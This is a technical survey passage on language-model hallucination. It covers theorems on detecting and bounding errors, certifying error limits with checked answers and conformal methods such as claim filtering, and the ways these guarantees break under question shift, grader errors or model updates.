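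The theorem is that a detector can succeed for every choice the adversary makes if and only if some method can eventually identify the real world from the same examples. This identification problem is called language identification in the limit and dates back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls Gold's results "drastically negative". Few lists of worlds allow identification, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which ones do.

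In the simple direction of the proof, a method has already identified the real world, and the detector searches the model's statements for one that is false there. The other direction uses a detector to identify the real world. The method first discards every world that contradicts a true statement it has seen. This test can't remove any worlds that contain all the real truths plus some falsehoods, so the method also runs the detector on each remaining world's statements, as if a language model had produced them. The detector eventually flags the worlds with extra statements as hallucinating, and the method picks the first world on the list that passes both tests.

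A small example shows why true statements are not enough. In one possible world, every statement is true. For each statement, there is also a world in which only that statement is false. The language model can produce every statement, so it hallucinates in all these worlds except the first.

The adversary can hold back statement 1 and show the others. Statement 1 might be false, so the detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. The adversary then shows statement 1, which proves it true, and holds back another statement that has not yet appeared. By repeating this, the adversary eventually shows every statement, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates. But the detector has wrongly guessed infinitely many times that it does, because it can't distinguish a false statement from a true one it has not seen yet.

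Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the "true statements" of each world are the multiples of a number, and state that no detector exists for it. This appears to be a mistake. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually settles on the right value, which identifies the world, so by their own theorem a detector does exist. The error does not affect the theorem.

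Labelled errors change the result. A detector that receives every statement with a label of true or false can succeed for any countable list of worlds. As soon as it receives a statement labelled false that the model can produce, it guesses that the model hallucinates. If such a statement exists, the detector will eventually receive it, and if none exists, the detector will never raise a false alarm.

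The theorem concerns a much stricter task than a consistency check. In that task, a single false statement among infinitely many counts as hallucination, the detector must handle the worst case, and there are no questions or prompts. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, points out that internal signals can still predict errors on average. The positive result is also far from a certificate, since it doesn't establish how many labelled errors a detector needs or what the error rate is after 1,000 labels. Karbasi and colleagues leave open the number needed, whether a detector can cope with incorrect labels, and whether it is easier to detect only hallucination rates above a threshold.

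### What the proofs of unavoidable hallucination show

Other theorems are about producing errors instead of detecting them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model which predicts text well must sometimes hallucinate, even under ideal conditions. The result concerns facts that can't be inferred from other facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

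Alan Turing found that the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, about 20% of the birthdays the model would need are missing from it. A model that imitates the data still produces dates for the people whose birthdays are missing, and almost all of these guesses are wrong.

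The 2025 paper by OpenAI extends this to other kinds of error by comparing writing with classification. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Suppose we use a model as a classifier, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. We test it on an equal mix of training statements and random errors. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

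Here δ (not the δ in a certificate) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training data.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Twice the misclassification rate is the share of errors above the cut-off plus the share of training statements below it.
2. Each error above the cut-off has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the share of errors there is no higher than the probability that the model produces one of them.
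3. The share of training statements below the cut-off is at most δ plus the model's total probability below the cut-off. That probability is made up of errors and of valid statements, and the valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E|.

Adding these up gives the model's whole error rate plus |V|/|E| and δ, which is the formula rearranged. For example, if a model misclassifies 10% of statements, it should make errors at least about 20% of the time when it writes, provided the last two terms are small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%.

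The rule about facts that appear once also subtracts a correction for the amount of data, (35 + 6 ln N) / √N for N training examples. With a million examples, the correction is 12 percentage points, so the 20% in the birthday example would fall to about 8%. With a billion, it is half a point.

A system can avoid the errors these bounds predict by abstaining. OpenAI's paper describes one that answers only from a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it also doesn't imitate its training text, so δ is large and the bound no longer requires any errors. The paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Such a system might be of little use, but the theorem doesn't rule out a low error rate among answered questions.

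Yona and colleagues summarise two other kinds of proof. The first shows that no computable model can learn every true function or verify every truth. A model can still avoid false answers by declining to answer. The second shows that reducing hallucinations below a critical level greatly reduces the variety of what the model can produce. Declining to answer doesn't avoid this trade-off, because it also reduces variety.

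Karpowicz's theorems are about how a model combines the knowledge in its parts. Ideally, a model would report its knowledge truthfully, show no more confidence than its parts support, use every relevant part, and give the best answer its knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the parts can do all four when the parts compete over a fact they all contain. Abstention doesn't remove this conflict. If a model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but not about how the talks ended, refusing to answer avoids a false claim but leaves out the information it has.

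These theorems do not prove that any answer is false. In one of them, Karpowicz measures how much confidence a model adds when it combines its parts. In a worked example, a tiny model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", yet the measure is well above zero. Treating two parts as one changes the measure without changing the model's output.

Karpowicz also argues that, in the worst case, no internal signal can certify truth, because truth lies outside the model. Under certain conditions, a checker can still certify that the supplied evidence supports an answer. This guarantees faithfulness but not factuality, so an answer that repeats a document's mistake would pass.

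A certificate gives a maximum number of errors, but all of the theorems about producing errors give, at best, a minimum. They can explain why a model is often wrong before a check, but not how often it is wrong afterwards.

### Does agreement track truth well enough?

Defenders of consistency checks can reply, with good evidence, that answers that agree are more likely to be true in practice. Both the *Nature* study and Joo and colleagues' test found that right answers tend to vary less than wrong ones. We clearly do not live in the extreme world where every stable answer is false.

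But researchers learned this by labeling answers as correct or incorrect against references. Without those labels, they could not have computed any AUROC in these studies and would have known only that some answers vary more than others.

When a heuristic meets an error target in a test, that doesn't prove a limit for other questions. Lee and colleagues tested two heuristic methods that used an entailment model's guesses to fill in missing labels, with a target error rate of at most 25% among answered questions. Both methods met the target with GPT-3.5, with measured rates from 3% to 20% depending on the method and the score. The researchers could verify this because people had labelled the answers.

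Labels that others have already collected, such as those in a public benchmark, can help a developer choose between methods, but they can't show the error rate among accepted answers to the developer's own questions. That rate depends on how many answers are wrong before the check and how many of those errors the model repeats. To measure it, the developer needs correctness labels for answers to a random sample of their own questions, and can also use those labels to calculate a limit.

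## Can a consistency score be given a guarantee?

A developer can give a consistency score a guarantee by keeping the score's formula and using checked answers to set a new threshold.

### Certifying a threshold with 1,000 checked answers

Suppose a developer collects a random sample of 1,000 user questions, has a model answer each one, and pays experts to check the answers. The experts find 250 wrong. The model also gives ten sampled answers to each question, and the consistency score is the number that match the main answer. Before looking at the experts' verdicts, the developer chooses three thresholds to test: a score of ten, a score of at least eight, and no minimum score.

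The binomial bound gives an upper limit for each threshold. To keep 95% confidence overall when choosing among three thresholds, each bound uses a third of δ = 0.05 and so must hold with 98.3% confidence.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Limit, if this were the only threshold | Limit, corrected for three thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten match | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 7.9% |
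| At least eight match | 600 | 42 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| None | 1,000 | 250 | 25.0% | 27.4% | 28.0% |

The developer can therefore certify a 10% limit by requiring eight matches, and the system will answer about 60% of questions. Up to 44 wrong answers among the 600 would still have met that limit. Requiring ten matches would certify an 8% limit, but the system would answer only about 40% of questions. The three corrected limits all hold at once with 95% confidence, so the developer can compare them before choosing.

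### The floor set by self-consistent errors

None of the three thresholds can certify a 3% limit. The strictest possible threshold is ten matches out of ten, and 5% of the answers that meet it are wrong. The score can't separate these self-consistent errors from the 380 right answers with the same value.

More checked answers would help only a little. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, the limit for full agreement would fall from 7.9% to 5.8%. It would approach 5% as the calibration set grew, but never fall below it. Given 20 wrong answers among 400, the binomial calculation also shows, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at least 3.3%. A 3% limit would therefore very probably be false, and the calibration correctly fails to certify it.

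The lowest error rate that a consistency threshold can reach is usually

floor = s / (s + r)

where s is the share of all questions with a self-consistent error and r is the share with a fully consistent right answer. In the example, s is 2% and r is 38%, so the floor is 5%. If a better model makes just as many self-consistent errors but gives consistent right answers to 78% of questions, the floor falls to 2.5%. This matters because Tan and colleagues found that larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones.

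The developer can also get below the floor by adding information that separates the tied answers. Suppose the system also requires another company's model to give the same answer, and this removes 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 60 of the 380 right ones. That leaves 325 answers, five of them wrong, an observed error rate of 1.5%. After correcting for the choice among four rules, the upper confidence limit is 3.9%, too high to certify a 3% error rate. With 3,000 questions and the same proportions, it would be 2.7%, which is low enough. As with a threshold, the developer has to choose the extra rule before seeing which answers are wrong, or test it on new questions.

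### Certifying short answers with fewer human judgements

Checking thousands of answers is expensive. Lee and colleagues developed selective generation, a method that needs fewer human judgements and also chooses between scores. It counts an answer as right if the answer entails the reference answer.

The method can use two scores. One is the probability of the model's greedy answer. The other is a consistency score,

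score = (1/K) Σ [1 − P(contradiction)]

where the sum runs over K sampled answers and P(contradiction) is the entailment model's probability that a sample contradicts the greedy answer. A sample that is merely unrelated counts as agreement, which makes the score more lenient than one that requires entailment.

People judge some of the generated answers. For the rest, an entailment model compares each answer with a reference answer and assigns a pseudo-label, "right" or "wrong". These questions still need reference answers, so the method only saves people the work of comparing answers.

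Pseudo-labels contain mistakes, and a limit calculated directly from them could be too low. Lee and colleagues correct for this with an identity. Among the answers the system shows,

error rate = marked wrong + (wrong but marked right) − (right but marked wrong)

where each term is a share of the answers shown. The human judgements provide an upper limit on the second term and a lower limit on the third. The larger set without human judgements provides an upper limit on the first. Suppose the limits are 12% marked wrong, at most 2% wrong but marked right, and at least 3% right but marked wrong. The error rate is then at most 12 + 2 − 3 = 11%. Each of the three limits can fail, so they have to share the overall δ.

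The full procedure is:

1. Pick a threshold for the score and find the answers that pass it.
2. Calculate one limit directly from the human-judged answers and another from the pseudo-labelled ones, and combine them according to how many answers of each kind there are.
3. Loosen the threshold if the combined limit is below the target ε, and tighten it otherwise. Each step halves the range of thresholds left to search.
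4. Do this for the probability score, for the consistency score, and for a rule that requires an answer to pass both.
5. Among the options that meet the target, choose the one whose limit is closest to it, since a stricter limit than necessary usually means answering fewer questions.

The number of steps is fixed in advance, so δ can be divided among all the thresholds and options. The theorem states that

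P_Z{ P(wrong | answered) ≤ Û } ≥ 1 − δ

where Û is the limit the procedure reports. If no threshold meets the target, the procedure reports the lowest limit it found, which is above ε. A developer whose target is below the floor would therefore learn that it is out of reach.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on questions people had typed into Google, with a target of at most 25% wrong among the answers shown and δ = 0.02. They used two old models, GPT-3.5 and the much weaker Alpaca 7B. People had judged about 4,600 of GPT-3.5's answers and 7,400 of Alpaca's. Lee and colleagues kept a fifth of these for testing, and the method used three quarters of the rest, along with 10,000 answers that people had not judged.

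| Method | GPT-3.5: answered | GPT-3.5: wrong among answered | Alpaca: answered | Alpaca: wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, choosing between scores | 73% | 15.9% | 32% | 6.9% |
| Certified, consistency score only | 78% | 17.9% | 32% | 7.0% |
| Probability score only (could not certify 25%) | 28% | 6.1% | 16% | 3.6% |
| Two heuristics, consistency score | 79–82% | 18–20% | 32–34% | 7.0–7.3% |
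| Certified from human judgements only, consistency score | 86% | 22.1% | 41% | 9.8% |

The choice of score made a large difference. With answer probability alone, the procedure could not certify the target for either model. GPT-3.5 answered a few percentage points fewer of the questions when the procedure chose the score automatically than when it used the consistency score from the start, but a developer may not know in advance which score is better.

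The heuristics, which rely on the pseudo-labels without limiting their errors, also met the target, but they have no proof that they will. With the consistency score, they let the model answer slightly more questions than the certified method did. Their thresholds can also be far too strict. On another set of questions with a 15% target, the heuristics let GPT-3.5 answer only 2–13% of the questions, with at most 0.5% of those answers wrong. The certified method let it answer 85%, with 9.2% wrong.

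Lee and colleagues conclude that pseudo-labels let the method nearly match a version that uses all the human judgements, and exceed it on Alpaca. But they average that version's results over both scores. With the consistency score alone, it answered clearly more questions than the pseudo-label method on both models, as the last row shows. (The 41% is calculated from the published average.) It used a third more human judgements, so part of its advantage comes from more data. A developer who can collect the extra judgements may do better with the simpler version.

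In 100 random splits of the data, the measured error rate stayed within the target about as often as the theorem requires. But the certified error rates are well below 25%, especially for Alpaca. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound may be needed, which would let the system answer more questions.

They also tried grading by exact match with the reference, which needs no human judgements. With GPT-3.5 and the probability score, this never certified the target in 100 attempts. Exact match counts "Tom Felton" as wrong when the reference is "Thomas Andrew Felton", so the measured error rate is far too high.

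Conformal alignment, a related method, came out at about the same time. According to Lee and colleagues, it also limits the error rate among selected outputs, for tasks in which the model works from a supplied context. It needs additional labelled data to train a score that predicts whether an output is correct.

### Limiting wrong answers among all questions

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also calibrate a consistency score, but they give the weaker guarantee, which limits wrong answers as a share of all questions.

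Their main score is a match count. Gemini Pro, an early Google model, gives one answer at a temperature of 0 and ten more at 0.9. The same model then rates how similar each of the ten is to the first, given the question, and ratings above a cut-off count as matches. In a cheaper version, the model reads all ten answers at once and states how many match. The score is the average of the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives to each:

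expected match count = Σ i × P(the model writes "i")

This version requires token probabilities, but it can take values such as 8.7, so it produces fewer ties.

Their calibration rule requires (wrong answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) to be at most α. If the developer already knew the result for the next question, they could pool it with the n calibration questions and choose the least strict threshold at which at most a share α of the n + 1 questions are answered wrongly. Because the questions are exchangeable, the next one is no more likely than the others to be among the errors, so its chance of a wrong answer would average at most α. Since the result is actually unknown, the rule adds 1 to count it as an error. This can only make the threshold stricter, which never adds wrong answers, so the bound still holds.

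The added 1 matters most for small calibration sets. When calibrated on 20 trivia questions with α = 10%, the rule let through wrong answers on 6.4% of test questions on average, compared with 12.5% without the added 1. With 800 calibration questions, the two rates were almost equal. If α is 5%, a developer needs at least 19 calibration questions, because with fewer, 1 / (n + 1) is above 5% and the system must always abstain.

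The next table gives the results with the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences (puzzles about when someone could have gone somewhere) and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Questions and limit | Score | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 41% | 1.5% | 3% |
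| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 33% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Answer probability | 61% | 3.8% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Match count | 14% | 13.4% | 16% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 12% | 14.2% | 16% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Answer probability | 37% | 14.3% | 23% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 100% | 0% | – |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 65% | 7.1% | 20% |
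| TriviaQA, 10% | Answer probability | 54% | 6.2% | 14% |

The limit held in every row. The match scores worked much better than answer probability on Temporal Sequences, where answers are often long and their probabilities depend heavily on length.

On TriviaQA, the match count was useless under a 10% error limit. Even when the system answered only if all ten samples matched, it got more than 10% of all questions wrong, so the rule made it abstain every time. The published averages include one smaller calibration run in which the rule did let the system answer when all ten matched. Those averages imply that all ten samples matched on about 81% of questions, and that about 15% of those answers were wrong. This is a floor on the error rate like the one in the worked example, measured on real questions. Some of it may come from Gemini Pro rating different answers as similar rather than from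 errors the model repeated.

The expected match count broke the ties but ranked the tied answers badly. With the 10% limit, the system answered 35% of questions and got about 20% of those wrong, roughly the same error rate as when it answered nearly every question. It met the limit by answering fewer questions, which gave users no more reason to trust the answers they received.

The results for the high-probability versions of the method are harder to use. With ten calibration questions from Temporal Sequences and a 10% target, the published upper limits average 0% for the version based on the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality and 7% for one based on relative entropy. These can't be valid 95% limits, because even ten right answers out of ten can't support one below 26%. The Hoeffding–Bentkus version also let through 13% wrong answers on TriviaQA with 100 calibration questions and a 10% target.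 The third version was much more cautious than the average-limit rule, abstaining on 29% of Temporal Sequences questions rather than 12% with a 10% limit and 3,200 calibration questions. The binomial bound in the worked example would be safer for a developer who needs high confidence.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also account for mistakes in automatic grading, which they measured by checking 100 answers to each set of questions by hand. On Temporal Sequences, grading by word overlap (F1) made 45 mistakes, and grading by how many of the reference's words appeared in the answer made 13. They therefore asked the language model to compare each answer with the reference, which made four mistakes with a suitable cut-off. By the same calibration argument, the true error rate is on average at most five percentage points above the measured one, so limiting the measured rate to 5% limits the true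 rate to 10% on average. On TriviaQA, where word matching made no mistakes, the gap is on average at most one point.

### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that makes an answer less specific until it is probably correct. A system that can only answer or abstain would have to withhold a whole biography because of one wrong date.

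They derive this from conformal prediction, which normally produces a set of possible answers. A vague answer can stand for such a set. "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every more specific statement that entails it, including the true one that names the farm. If the set contains the truth, the vague answer is correct. The user reads one text, whereas the method of Quach and colleagues gives them a set of answers to choose from.

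Mohri and Hashimoto count an answer as correct if the reference entails it, whereas Lee and colleagues require the answer to entail the reference. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932", the first rule accepts "It opened in the 1930s", while the second rejects it as too vague. The first rule also rejects a right answer with a false claim added, which the second allows. The same error limit is therefore a different guarantee under each rule.

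Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims.
2. It writes five more answers at a temperature of 1, and each claim's score is the number of these that contain it. GPT-4's stated confidence breaks ties.
3. For each calibration answer, people check every claim. The developer then finds the answer's safe threshold, the lowest score at which this threshold and all stricter ones leave only correct claims.
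4. The developer sorts the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new question, the system removes every claim that scores below this threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a new text.

Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim with a score of 2 is false. The safe threshold is just above 2, and it also removes the true claim that scored 1. With 50 calibration answers and α = 20%, the developer uses the 41st lowest safe threshold. A new answer's safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks, so it has a 41/51 chance, or about 80%, of being among the lowest 41. In that case, every remaining claim is correct.

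This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and it counts an empty answer as correct. It limits the share of all questions whose final text contains a false claim, so the non-empty texts could be wrong more often than that limit.

Self-consistent errors limit this method too. If a false claim appears in all five extra answers, a filter based only on sample counts can't remove it without removing every claim. If 10 or more of the 50 calibration answers contained such a claim, the 41st safe threshold would be above the top score, and the system would return an empty answer to every question. Breaking ties by stated confidence reduces this problem, but only if the model states less confidence in its repeated errors than in its true claims.

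Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, Google search questions and mathematics problems, with 50 inputs of each type. They checked the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier work that relied on crowd workers. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. The filter raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On the search questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On the mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims produced a similar gain.

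The filtered texts can still be useful. GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy included a date and place of birth and three nominations for a literary award. The filter removed these and kept the claims about his career.

With so few examples, results vary widely. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split the 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of correct texts had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of this variation comes from the small test sets, but a developer who calibrates once with 25 answers could still be far from the target.

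Removing claims is more of a problem for reasoning than for biographies. In one mathematics example, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i. It calculated two correctly, made a sign error in the third, and gave 3i as the total when the right answer is i. The filtered text kept the two correct steps and dropped the total, so it contained no false claims but didn't answer the question. A filter could also delete an early step and leave a later one that depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims must be coherent as well as factual.

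### Keeping more of the answer

Meeting a strict guarantee can require removing most of the text. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied Mohri and Hashimoto's approach to GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. A filter based on how often claims recurred kept only 24% of the claims on average when it was set to guarantee, with 90% probability, that an answer contained no false claims.

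Cherian and colleagues first improved the score by combining four scores: how often a claim recurred, the model's stated confidence in it, its position in the answer, and the token probability from asking the model to evaluate it. They used a separate set of questions to learn the weights that kept the most claims after calibration. The share of claims kept rose to 39% with the same 90% guarantee.

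The guaranteed probability can also vary between answers. The program then tries to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and reports how likely the result is to be free of errors. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee left nearly all of it in place. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities were between 50% and 85%.

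The reported probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among answers given a probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% should contain no false claims, on average over calibration sets. These probabilities are more informative than a single limit for all answers because they show which answers are riskier. But a medical answer given a 63% probability still has a 37% chance of containing at least one false claim, and the reader doesn't know which claim it might be.

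On biographies, the scores were less informative, and Cherian and colleagues relaxed the target to at most three false claims per text. They also found that Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold met the target on average but failed more often for people whose Wikipedia pages had few visitors. When they let the threshold depend on popularity, the error rate was close to the target for every group. The system kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

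These experiments covered more than 8,500 biographies and nearly 5,000 medical questions, which needed far more labels than people could provide. A language model checked the biographies against passages from Wikipedia. For the medical questions, GPT-3.5 judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and a language model wrote many of the reference answers. Physicians wrote them for only 201 questions in one of the datasets. The guarantee therefore concerns claims that GPT-3.5 would mark as unsupported. Unlike the methods of Lee and colleagues and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, this method doesn't allow for GPT-3.5's mistakes. A developer could add such an allowance by having experts check a random sample of the labels.

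Labels are easier to get for code, because a developer can run each generated program on a set of tests and record whether it passes. The same binomial calculation applies, counting failed programs as errors. The certificate would bound how often the system shows a program that fails such tests, but a program can pass them all and still contain a bug.

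## When does the guarantee stop holding?

A certificate can fail even if its proof is correct, because the proof assumes that future questions resemble the calibration questions, that the labels are right, and that the model still behaves as it did during calibration. Any of these assumptions can stop being true after launch, often without a visible change in the system.

### A different mix of questions

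Take the developer who certified a 10% limit by requiring at least eight matching samples out of ten. In calibration, the system answered 600 questions and got 42 wrong. Suppose 480 of them were easy, with 19 errors (4%), and 120 were hard, with 23 errors (19%). If half of the answered questions are hard a year later, the error rate will be about 11.5%, over the limit, even though the model is as accurate as before on each kind of question.

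Samples usually disagree more on hard questions, so a falling acceptance rate can warn the developer of a problem without new labels. But the rate can stay high if the new questions concern common misconceptions. The developer needs fresh labels to measure the error rate, and small samples often miss a rise. Suppose the developer checks 100 shown answers a month and treats 16 or more errors as an alarm. If the true error rate is 10%, this gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the rate has risen to 15%, the check detects the rise only 43% of the time. With 300 answers and an alarm at 40 or more errors, it detects the rise about 81% of the time.

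If the developer knows the new mix of questions, reweighting can correct the calibration without new labels. In the example, each hard question should count four times as much as each easy one. The 120 hard answers then carry half the total weight, so the estimate from all 600 labels is as noisy as one from only about 384 equally weighted labels. The correction also assumes that the error rate within each kind of question has stayed the same.

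Often nobody knows the new mix of questions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) weights calibration questions by how close they are to the new prompt. On exam questions from many subjects, this was more reliable than the standard method, which met its target less often when the subject changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which domain a question comes from, but its guarantee requires that classifier to be well calibrated.

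Some shifts do little harm. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) concede that their assumption of independent draws from one source may be too strong, but they report that abstention rules from one dataset worked well on another. Both datasets contain short Python exercises, so this was a mild test.

### Updating the threshold from feedback

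A developer who can't predict the shift can adjust the threshold as users respond. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, do this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings:

1. Start with 1,000 possible thresholds, all with equal weight.
2. For each question, pick a threshold at random in proportion to the weights, and show the answer if its consistency score is high enough.
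3. Record the user's rating if the system answered.
4. Give a loss of about 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one, and roughly the target error rate for an abstention.
5. Apply this loss to every threshold that would have led to the same decision, and reduce the weights of thresholds with high losses.

Step 5 speeds up learning. A thumbs-down for an answer that scored 0.8 counts against every threshold up to 0.8, because the answer would have been shown at any of them.

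The theorem needs no calibration set and makes no assumption about where the questions come from. It holds even if an opponent picks each question after watching the system's earlier decisions. But it limits only the error rate over the whole stream, and that limit exceeds the target by a margin that shrinks slowly as the stream grows. With a 10% target, 60,000 questions and 95% confidence, the limit is about 15% for a system that answers everything and 19% for one that answers 60% of questions.

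Lee, Jung and Park tested streams of 60,000 questions that mixed TriviaQA with the harder Natural Questions. The target was 10%.

| Share of harder questions | GPT-5.4, wrong among answered | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

The method missed its target when most questions were hard, although the results were within the theorem's allowance. In another test, a language model chose questions to cause errors. It began with hard questions, which made the system abstain more, and then mixed in easier ones. The error rate still stayed below that test's 20% target.

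The ratings in the main tests came from GPT-5.4-nano, which could see the reference answers and agreed with people on 92% of about 4,300 answers. The 8% disagreement is nearly as large as the 10% target. If the disagreement rate were the same for the answers shown, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 18% when the measured rate is 10%. Real users have no reference answer, and someone who believes a false answer may give it a thumbs-up.

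The update rule also affects how quickly a method returns to its target after a shift. In an image-classification test in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026), one rule missed the target for a long time, while another recovered quickly.

### Groups hidden by the average

Even when the overall error rate is 5%, the rate on one topic can be much higher. If a tenth of the answers shown are about tax and 30% of those are wrong, a random check of 300 answers would include about 30 on tax, of which about nine would be wrong. The developer would notice the higher rate only by sorting the results by topic.

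Such differences occur in practice. In Lee, Jung and Park's mixed streams, the error rate was 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA, whatever the mix. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single threshold can be too strict for some prompts and too loose for others. Its method learns a correction for each prompt, which makes results more even, but the proved guarantee still holds only on average.

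Calibrating each group separately solves this for groups that the developer defines in advance, as *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) explains. But it requires extra labels, and its results are unstable in small groups. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) tried it with 24 groups. Over 100 runs, each group's result was close to the target on average but varied widely from run to run. Merging the groups into eight clusters made the results steadier, but they no longer matched the target exactly.

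Separate thresholds can even make coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, less equal across groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) studied predictions from survey data with a coverage target of 90%. With one threshold, coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% across 12 groups. Separate thresholds raised coverage in the lowest group to 92.5%, but they also raised it in groups that were already above the target, and the overall gap widened.

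### Wrong labels

Random labelling mistakes usually make a threshold too strict. *SCOPE* (2026) presents a method for certifying language models that judge which of two answers is better, and tests it with up to 20% of the calibration labels flipped at random. The true error rate among accepted judgements stayed below the 10% target and fell as more labels were flipped, but at 20%, many setups accepted almost nothing. This happens because when most answers are right, random flips add more apparent errors than they conceal. If the true error rate is 7% and 10% of labels are flipped, the measured rate is 15.6%.

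A lenient grader has the opposite effect, and *SCOPE*'s test doesn't cover it. Suppose a language model grades the answers. It marks a share s of the wrong answers as wrong, and a share f of the right ones. If m is the share it marks wrong overall, the true error rate is

e = (m − f) / (s − f)

If a grader catches 60% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 1% of answers that contain none, a measured hallucination rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 6.8%. Further tests with the same grader would not reveal the difference.

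*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the grader's two rates on a small set with human labels and includes them in the statistical test. This makes the limit looser. If people find 40 wrong answers and the grader caught 24 of them, s could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 75%. Even if m and f are known exactly, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 10%.

The grader can also be certified. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language model judge searches the web when it is unsure and passes the case to a person if it is still unsure. The thresholds for being unsure are set using human labels so that, with high probability, the share of wrong verdicts stays below a chosen limit. If the judge gives verdicts on 100 answers, marks 5 as wrong, and errs on at most 3, then at most 8 of those answers are wrong. People still have to judge the cases it passes on.

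Even accurate labels depend on how "right" is defined. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that definitions based on entailment can accept incomplete or misleading answers. For code, *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2026) counts a program as correct if it passes a large enough share of automatically generated tests. The paper cites earlier work in which measured success fell when the test suites grew, so a limit that holds for one set of tests may not hold for a more thorough one.

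### A changed model

Calibration labels apply to one model's answers. Lee and colleagues note that the distribution in their theorem changes with the model, even if the questions stay the same, so the certificate no longer holds after the model is updated.

Providers don't always make updates obvious. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) used DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" service, which nominally ran version V3.2. Data returned in the same period contained a different model name, V4 Flash, so the model may have changed during the study or shortly afterwards.

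Changing only a model's settings can also break a guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on multiple-choice and classification questions, with a 90% coverage target. They ran each model at temperature 0.5 in a compressed, 4-bit form, and calibrated it either with the same settings or with one of 11 other combinations of temperature and numerical precision. The table gives the average coverage across models.

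| Questions | Same settings | Average of other settings | Worst setting for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Changing the temperature can break the guarantee. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.3 and two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.1. A rule that keeps every option above 0.25 keeps the right one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02, and the same rule drops the right option. Consistency scores change too, because a lower temperature makes samples more likely to repeat the same error.

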